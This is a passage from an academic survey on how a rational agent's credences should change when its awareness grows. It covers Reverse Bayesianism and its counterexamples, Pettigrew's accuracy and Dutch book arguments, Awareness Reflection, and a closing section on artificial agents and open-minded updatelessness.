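In The Other Tails, someone is about to watch the toss of a ten pence coin she knows is fair. She thinks the tails side always shows a lion, so she has credence 0.5 in "heads", in "tails" and in "lion". Then she becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. Her starting credences match the guest's, but the new design gives her no reason to think tails is more likely than heads. "Heads" and "tails" should stay equal, and only "lion" should lose credence to "Stonehenge".

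| | P, before | P+, after |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Bob | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Other tenant | – | 0.10 |
| Total for "tenant" | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lion | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Stonehenge | – | 0.10 |
| Total for "tails" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As Steele and Stefánsson point out, the coin example is also a counterexample to Awareness Rigidity. Of the propositions that used to cover every possibility, "heads or lion" covers the fewest new ones, so it is the old domain, T*. Her new credence in T* is 0.9. Her credence in "lion" given T* is therefore 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, but the rule requires 0.5.

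They class the case as a partial refinement because only tails now comes in two versions. Judged by the length of states, however, it is an expansion, because "tails and lion" stays the same length and the discovery only adds "tails and Stonehenge". Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational person can violate Awareness Rigidity in an expansion. If length is the test, the coin case is an example of a rational person doing so.

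Mahtani was arguing against the general ratio rule that Bradley defended in 2017 and a restricted rule in a draft by Steele and Stefánsson. She did not target Karni and Vierø, because their theorems are about mutually exclusive states, but the coin example also counts against their awareness consistency axiom. "Heads" and "tails and lion" are mutually exclusive states, and Stonehenge can count as a new consequence of tossing the coin. Before the discovery, the agent would have been indifferent between a prize for heads and the same prize for a lion. Awareness consistency requires her to stay indifferent, but she should now prefer the bet on heads.

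### From a norm to a sufficient condition

Steele and Stefánsson's draft applied the ratio rule to propositions A and B only if the growth in awareness was evidentially irrelevant to A versus B. This condition held in two cases, either when A and B both had credence 0 given the new possibilities or when the ratio of their credences given those possibilities equaled their old ratio.

The draft rule works for the guest. The landlord and Bob are both incompatible with "other tenant", so their ratio must stay the same. Given "other tenant", "tenant" is certain and "landlord" is impossible, so the ratio between those two can change. But the rule fails for the coin, because discovering a new picture would make a fair coin seem biased. "Heads" and "lion" are both incompatible with "Stonehenge", so the rule keeps them equal. If Stonehenge receives 0.1, heads and lion fall to 0.45 each, and the total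 for tails rises to 0.55.

Steele and Stefánsson accept the objection and credit Mahtani with prompting the revision. Their revised principle, Restricted Reverse Bayesianism, also requires Awareness Rigidity to hold for A and B in particular. Together, the two conditions entail that the ratio stays the same, because Awareness Rigidity preserves it within the old domain and evidential irrelevance prevents the new possibilities from changing it.

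The coin case is not a counterexample to the revised principle, because "lion" fails the additional condition. But the revised principle no longer gives guidance on what to believe. Steele and Stefánsson present it as a sufficient condition for the ratios to stay the same, and say explicitly that it is not a substantive norm. For example, it applies to a tenant who realises that her flat might be sold and sees no connection between this and whether her new neighbours will be noisy, but it doesn't determine whether she ought to see one.

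Mahtani further concludes that, because the two cases have the same form but call for different answers, no formal restriction seems able to make the ratio rule give the right result in both. But the cases have the same form only if we ignore the coin-watcher's knowledge that the chance of tails is 0.5. The guest knows no such chance. A rule could first match credences to known chances, and preserve ratios only where those chances don't settle the credences. It would keep "heads" and "tails" at 0.5 and still let the guest raise her credence in "tenant".

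An exception for chances is too narrow, though. Suppose a manager has credence 0.5 that a colleague is in the office, because she said she might come in, and he assumes that otherwise she is at home. Then he realises that she could be working at the library. He knows no relevant chance, but it still seems reasonable to leave "in the office" at 0.5 and take the library's credence from "at home", because his evidence was about whether she would come in and the library has no bearing on that. A formal rule might capture this if it also took account of what each credence was based on. Mahtani's argument does not exclude such a rule, but it shows that the old credences in these few propositions are not enough to determine the new ones.

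### Where the missing information comes from

Mahtani finds the missing information in dispositional attitudes, which a person can have towards a proposition without being able to bring it to mind. Suppose the singer turns out to be another tenant. A guest on her first visit to what looks like communal accommodation would be mildly surprised, while a close friend who has often stayed in the same small flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so their different reactions would have no explanation if they had no attitude to the idea.

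If people already had credences in propositions that had not yet come to mind, ordinary conditionalization can explain many of the changes in credence when they do. Something in the singer's tone might both bring another tenant to mind and make it more likely that the singer is one, but catching sight of a Stonehenge coin would not make tails more likely. Mahtani only sketches this account, and sets aside radically new concepts and childhood learning. The account is weakest where a possibility comes to mind without any new evidence.

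Bradley accepts that the objection to the ratio rule is "completely sound" but rejects the cure. Bradley separates four levels of awareness:

- possibilities that a person is attending to;
- possibilities on which she has an opinion that she is not attending to, such as whether there is milk in her fridge;
- possibilities she could easily conceive of but has no opinion on, such as whether most people in Kathmandu keep milk in theirs;
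- possibilities she cannot conceive of, as ancient Egyptians could not have conceived of a smartphone's battery life.

Mahtani's cases belong to the middle levels, which leaves the last one without a solution.

Bradley also doubts that a disposition can justify a credence. Someone who has never heard of quetzals might be disposed to accept an even bet on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q", but this disposition gives him no reason to have credence 0.5 that quetzals can fly. The example works against the view that credences are simply dispositions to bet, but works less well against Mahtani's case of the close friend, whose astonishment comes from years of knowing the flat and would justify a low credence in another tenant.

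*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) offers a different diagnosis. A person must first revise her picture of what the possibilities are and decide which new propositions correspond to her old ones. This stage concerns only the identity of propositions. She then extends her credences to the new possibilities, and the ratio rule applies at this second stage. Unlike the two-step reply, this account includes no learning after awareness grows.

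Bradley adopts an earlier version of this idea and shows how it removes the contradiction. The guest used to treat "Bob" and "tenant" as one possibility, which she can now translate as either "Bob" or "Bob or other tenant". The ratio rule gives the new tenant zero credence only if she uses both translations at once. If she chooses "Bob", the rule keeps her credences in Bob and the landlord equal. The coin-watcher can translate her old "tails" as "lion or Stonehenge", and the rule then keeps her total credence in those two equal to her credence in "heads".

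The new credences now depend on the choice of translation, although the ratios were supposed to determine them. Roussos proposes that people should choose conservatively and keep their earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities wherever the discovery has not disturbed it, but spells this out only for a special case. Conservatism alone may not separate Mahtani's two cases, because the division between landlord and tenants survives the discovery just as the division between heads and tails does. Bradley concedes that the rule still needs a fuller account of why one translation is better than another.

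Choosing a translation does not help with the cinema owner example either. "Thriller" clearly corresponds to "thriller, at high or low difficulty", so the ratio rule still keeps the filmgoer's credence in it at 0.5. To reach 0.64, she has to make the inference that Bradley treats as a later step, and the ratio rule does not specify when she should make it or how much it should change her credence.

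## Accuracy, betting and agents that expect discoveries

Counterexamples test a rule against judgments about particular cases. Philosophers can also derive a rule from general principles, as they have done for conditionalization. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (2022), Pettigrew takes six arguments for conditionalization and works out what each supports when a person's awareness grows without new evidence.

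### The arguments for conditionalization

One of the six, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, is about betting. If someone plans to respond to evidence in any way other than conditionalizing, a bookmaker can offer her bets that she considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

For example, suppose the filmgoer has credence 0.4 that the film is French and 0.25 that it is a thriller if it is French, but plans to raise her credence in "thriller" to 0.5 if she learns that it is French. A bookmaker pays her €25, and she will owe him €100 if the film is a thriller. If it is not French, they cancel this deal and she returns the €25. He also sells her, for €8, a ticket that pays €20 if the film is French. She considers both deals fair. If the film is French, she will then pay €50 for a bet that pays €100 if it is a thriller,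 which would cover her debt. She loses €25 on the thriller bets and gains €12 on the ticket, so she is €13 down. If the film is not French, she loses the €8 she paid for the ticket.

Other arguments replace money with accuracy, meaning how close credences are to the truth. A common measure gives a credence of q a penalty of (1 − q)² if the proposition is true and q² if it is false. The filmgoer's old credences give "thriller" a probability of 0.25 on the supposition that the film is French. Given that probability, her expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 if she adopts 0.25 as her new credence, and 0.25 if she adopts 0.5. A new credence of 0.25 has the lowest expected penalty. A measure is called strictly proper if every coherent set of credences has a better expected score than any rival when the expectation is calculated from that set. Greaves and Wallace showed in 2006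 that on all such measures, conditionalizing is the plan with the highest expected accuracy.

### What they support when awareness grows

Most of these arguments are about plans, and Steele and Stefánsson point out that nobody can plan for a specific possibility they have not yet conceived. A guest who asks herself what she would believe if she thought of a second tenant in Bob's flat has already thought of one. Pettigrew answers that a plan could be a disposition, since people can be disposed to react in a certain way to things they have never imagined. He also suggests that a plan could be a device for judging people afterwards, so that a response is rational if it belongs to some plan that would have been rational to adopt.

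Even so, the arguments from expected value fail. To calculate the expected value of a plan, a person must know what it would lead her to believe in each state. With ordinary evidence she does know, because in every French state she learns "French". But her states contain only propositions she has already considered, so they do not determine which new idea will occur to her. The arguments therefore rule out no response, a result that Pettigrew calls Anything Goes.

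The philosopher Alejandro Pérez Carballo suggested calculating the expectation on a person's behalf, using any credences that extend her old ones to cover the ways her awareness might grow. This leads to Conservatism, the rule that all old credences stay the same. Pettigrew replies that this argument begs the question by assuming that a person must keep judging from her old credences once new propositions appear.

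The sure-loss argument yields more, because it does not require expected values. It supports the Weak Reflection Principle, which says that a person's old credences must be a weighted average of the credences she might adopt under her plan. Suppose a man has credence 1/2 that his friend Jan is on the political left and 1/2 that she is on the right, and every discovery he might make would raise his credence in "left" to 7/12. A bookmaker can buy from him, for €6, a bet that pays €12 if Jan is on the left, and later sell it back to him for €7, so he loses €1 whatever he discovers. An argument from accuracy supports the same principle, because a person who violates it could have had other credences, before and after the discovery, that were more accurate in total however things turned out.

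But the principle permits some very odd plans. Suppose the man might learn to divide the left into socialists and communists, or the right into social and fiscal conservatives.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 6/12 | 6/12 |
| After dividing the left | 5/12 (3/12 socialist, 2/12 communist) | 7/12 |
| After dividing the right | 7/12 | 5/12 (2/12 social, 3/12 fiscal) |

He has no reason for either shift, yet the plan satisfies the principle because the two shifts average out. Pettigrew adds that if plans are only devices for judging people afterwards, the principle rules out nothing, because an imaginary alternative can balance any response.

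The principle can also be too strict in expansions. Suppose every discovery the agent might make would lower his total credence in the old possibilities. His old credences add up to 1, so they cannot be an average of new ones that add up to less. The bookmaker could sell him bets on all the old possibilities and later buy them back for less. But his mistake seems to be his earlier certainty that the list was complete, not his willingness to take a new possibility seriously.

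The last two arguments don't rely on plans. In the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's accuracy argument, a person who learns something stops caring how accurate she is in the states it rules out. She then uses her old credences to calculate expected accuracy and chooses the new credences that have the most of it, which are the ones conditionalization gives. The other argument replaces accuracy with the value of the choices that her credences lead to.

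To apply this to a refinement, suppose the man gives credence 1/3 to each of Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. He then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks he may now reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, which raises "liberal" to 1/2. But by his old credences, the expected penalty is about 0.667 if he keeps 1/3 in each of the three old propositions and about 0.708 if he moves to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. He has learned nothing that rules out a state, so by Gallow's argument he should stay at 1/3.

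The same argument gives no result for an expansion. If the man realises that Jan could be a leftist, his old credences no longer cover all the possibilities, so he cannot use them to calculate an expectation.

| Type of argument | Refinement | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of a plan | Anything Goes | Anything Goes |
| Avoiding sure loss or avoidable inaccuracy | Weak Reflection Principle | Weak Reflection Principle |
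| Expected value of the new credences | Conservatism | Anything Goes |

Awareness Rigidity requires conservatism about refinements, so one pair of arguments does support that rule. However, these arguments support the rule only for refinements, where the cinema owner example counts against it, and not for expansions, where it is more plausible.

Pettigrew takes the liberal example to show that Conservatism is too strict. It is less convincing than the cinema owner example, because it relies on dividing credence evenly among the labels the man happens to know. If he then heard of two kinds of conservative, his credence in "liberal" would fall from 1/2 to 2/5.

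### When old credences lose their authority

Pettigrew resolves the conflict by pointing out that Gallow's argument assumes the old credences keep their authority, since it uses them to evaluate the new ones. Pettigrew assumes that the same evidence can make several different sets of credences rational. A person's own set then has authority only because it is how she sees the world, and illness, bereavement or the discovery of a new possibility can make her stand back from it.

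In an expansion, an agent may also find a flaw in his old credences. Suppose a man thinks Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, with credence 1/3 in each. For each position, he would pay £1 for a bet that pays £3 if Jan holds it. If he buys all three bets, he breaks even if Jan holds one of these positions and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist. He therefore risks a loss with no chance of a gain, which he could not see until he thought of leftists.

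Usually only some of a person's credences lose their authority. Hearing of leftists may unsettle the man's credences about Jan's politics, but not his credences about how many white rhinos are left, and by Gallow's argument he should still keep those. Pettigrew suggests that credences tend to lose their authority when a person realises she would have started from different ones had she known of the new possibility. New evidence has this effect less often, because people have usually considered in advance that they might receive it. He concludes that rationality constrains responses to awareness growth less often than responses to evidence.

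One objection is that this lets people change their minds for no reason. If someone has credence 0.2 in rain tomorrow and then switches to 0.8 without new evidence, her two penalties total 0.68 whether or not it rains. If she had held 0.5 both times, they would have totaled 0.5. Pettigrew accepts this but replies that by the time she reconsiders, she can no longer choose 0.5 for both times. Keeping 0.2 would be better than switching if it stays dry and worse if it rains.

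The reply succeeds against the accuracy argument, but the view has a serious drawback. Pettigrew describes when credences lose their authority but denies that any norms govern when they should. If the man heard of leftists and abandoned his credences about rhinos as well, Pettigrew could call this unusual but not irrational.

### Expecting to discover something

People can expect to make a discovery even though they cannot plan for a specific one. Someone who goes to an arts festival may hope to find a genre she has never heard of. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar geoengineering, which means spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, so policymakers should expect side effects they cannot yet describe.

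Steele and Stefánsson represent this expectation with their more modest "subjective" catch-all. It stands for a broad class of possibilities that the agent thinks she may later be able to describe. She divides it when she makes a discovery, as with Shimony's catch-all.

Suppose a policymaker has credence 0.9 in the outcomes she can describe and 0.1 in the catch-all. In every outcome she can describe, deploying the particles is 10 units better than not deploying them. She should still decide against deployment if she thinks it would be more than 90 units worse if the catch-all is true. Steele and Stefánsson think she can base such an estimate on experience, such as how often the unforeseen effects of major technologies have been harmful.

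They also argue for a constraint on such an agent, which they call Awareness Reflection. If she predicts that the only thing that will happen by a certain time is that her awareness grows, then her credence in any proposition she already considers should equal the credence she now expects to have in it at that time. Let P₁, …, Pₙ be the credence functions she might have by then. Let Fᵢ be the proposition that she will have Pᵢ and will otherwise be just as rational and well informed as she is now. The principle says that P(A | Fᵢ) = Pᵢ(A). If F₁, …, Fₙ cover all the possibilities, it follows that

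P(A) = P(F₁) × P₁(A) + … + P(Fₙ) × Pₙ(A).

The informal argument is that her future self will be just like her but aware of more, so she has no reason to distrust that self's judgment. If she expects to become less confident of sunshine, she should be less confident now. The principle does not apply if she expects a drug or a life-changing experience to distort her thinking.

Steele and Stefánsson also give a Dutch book argument, adapted from one that Bas van Fraassen published in 1984. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in F, the proposition that greater awareness will lower her credence in sunshine to 0.2. But her current credence in sunshine given F is 0.4. A bookmaker sells her three bets at prices she considers fair:

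- for €20, a bet that pays €100 if F is true and it is sunny;
- for €20, a bet that pays €40 if F is false;
- for €10, a bet that pays €20 if F is true.

She has paid €50. If F is false, she receives €40, a net loss of €10. If F is true, she receives €20 from the third bet. The bookmaker then pays her another €20, which she now considers a fair price, for her promise to pay €100 if it is sunny. This promise cancels the first bet, so she again loses €10.

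The argument applies only to people who have credences about their own future credences. They need to know how a discovery might affect their opinions about things they already consider, but not what the discovery will be. Steele and Stefánsson therefore limit the principle to cases where the expected credence is well defined.

Awareness Reflection is stricter than the Weak Reflection Principle because the weights in the average must be the person's own credences in the various outcomes. But it is weaker than a plan to follow Reverse Bayesianism, because it limits what she can expect on average, not how she may respond to a particular discovery. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud and 0.2 in some other weather. She thinks that greater awareness is equally likely to leave her with 0.6 in sun and 0.2 in cloud, or the reverse. Her expected credence in each is 0.4, as Awareness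 Reflection requires, even though she is certain that the ratio between them will change from 1:1 to either 3:1 or 1:3.

### Credence in the unknown, and doubts about the prior

Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) extends their earlier theory to people who expect discoveries. It adds "none of the above" to the list of consequences. If a patient can take either of two drugs, and each can succeed, fail or do something she cannot describe, there are nine states, and she can fully describe only four of them.

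The model also assigns a utility to the unknown consequence, which is high for people who find the unknown exciting and low for people who fear it. An observer could detect this attitude in a person's choices. For example, a patient might bet that a new drug is more likely to succeed than an old one but still take the old one because she worries about unknown side effects. These choices would be inconsistent if she thought that success and failure were the only possible outcomes.

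When she discovers a third consequence, the ratios among the four describable states stay the same. So do the ratios among the other five, although each now splits into several states. But the ratio between the two groups can change, and so can the total credence she reserves for the unknown, which starts at 0.2 in this illustration.

| Sense of ignorance | Old describable states | Newly describable states | Still not fully describable |
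|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.80 | – | 0.20 |
| Shrinks | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Stays the same | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Grows | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Karni and Vierø suggest that exploring the Earth reduced people's sense of ignorance because fewer regions remained unknown, whereas discovering the structure of DNA increased it by raising new questions. Awareness Reflection would add a limit that their model lacks. If the patient were certain that greater awareness would lower her credence in the old describable states from 0.8 to 0.72, the principle would require her to lower it now.

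Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, models a person who doubts her own prior. She has second-order credences about which prior is right, and acts on the prior she considers most probable. Suppose she has second-order credence 0.9 in a prior that gives some proposition 1/2, and 0.1 in one that gives it 2/3, so she acts on 1/2. Then she becomes aware of a distinction that splits every state in two. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how to divide each state's probability between its two parts, so each prior can have many successors. If she spreads the 0.9 evenly over ten successors of the first prior, each receives 0.09. If she considers only one successor of the second prior, it keeps the full 0.1 and is now the most probable. Her credence in the proposition rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though she followed the ratio rule at both levels.

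This resembles Pettigrew's loss of authority, because a new possibility leads her to abandon her prior. But she switches only because she acts on the single most probable prior, and the switch depends on how many successors she considers for each prior. If she averaged over the priors instead, her credence would be about 0.517 before and after.

### Agents whose models of the world grow

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study agents with credences over causal models. Their example is a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, unaware that people might breed cobras to collect it. If at least one model he takes seriously can explain what he observes, he updates in the usual Bayesian way. Otherwise, he switches to a backup set of credences that his old credences do not constrain. The paper treats the backup as the analyst's description of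 how he would react, not as something he consciously believes, much as Pettigrew's plans can be understood as dispositions.

Artificial agents can also reach situations that their models do not include. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, consider an agent that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each situation. When it reaches a situation outside its model, it keeps its old estimates and uses their average as its first estimate for the new situation. If it values three known situations at 2, 4 and 9, it values the new one at 5. Zhu and colleagues cite Reverse Bayesianism as related work, but these estimates of value, unlike credences, do not have to add up to 1, so the agent can add a new one without lowering the others. They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero,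 assuming that unknown situations are very probably no better than the average known one.

Another problem arises when someone else can choose what a person becomes aware of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a principal who offers contracts to an agent whose costs she does not know. The agent can make her aware of cost levels she had not considered, and may have a strategic reason to do so. The model therefore preserves the ratios between her credences only for the types of agent she cannot rule out after the disclosure.

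The online post *Open-minded updatelessness* asks whether an agent that has committed to a plan should reconsider when it discovers a hypothesis missing from its prior. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its original prior, even after it learns more. Such commitments can benefit the agent when others can predict them, so the post warns that early artificial general intelligence systems might commit too soon.

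The post's example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly and moves first. Alice commits to daring whatever happens, because she expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her that some predictors may be "crazy" and dare regardless. A closed-minded Alice ignores the discovery and dares, so she crashes if the predictor is crazy. An open-minded Alice replaces her prior with the one she now thinks she should have had at the start, and follows the best policy under that prior.

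Suppose that winning is worth 1, swerving −1 and a crash −10, and let c be her revised credence that the predictor is crazy. Always daring has an expected value of (1 − c) × 1 + c × (−10) = 1 − 11c. Swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, because a normal predictor will foresee it and dare. Swerving is therefore better if c is above 2/11 (about 0.18).

Open-mindedness can also leave Alice worse off. A normal predictor can dare on purpose to make her think of crazy predictors, and she then receives −1 instead of 1. The post also considers a version that revises the plan only if this would not make the agent exploitable, but rejects it because it can require policies that look bad from the revised prior. A commenter who wrote an earlier post on commitment races objects that open-mindedness recreates the race, because agents could commit to crazy strategies in order to change each other's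 priors. The reply is that Alice would have chosen to swerve anyway if she had known about crazy predictors from the start. This defends her choice given the revised prior, but does not remove the incentive to manipulate that prior.

The post leaves open what credence Alice should give the new hypothesis. It mentions Reverse Bayesianism as an option, along with the objections of Mahtani and of Steele and Stefánsson. But the rule would not help Alice, because she started with only one hypothesis about the predictor and has no ratio to preserve. Her decision depends on whether that credence is above 2/11, which the rule does not determine.
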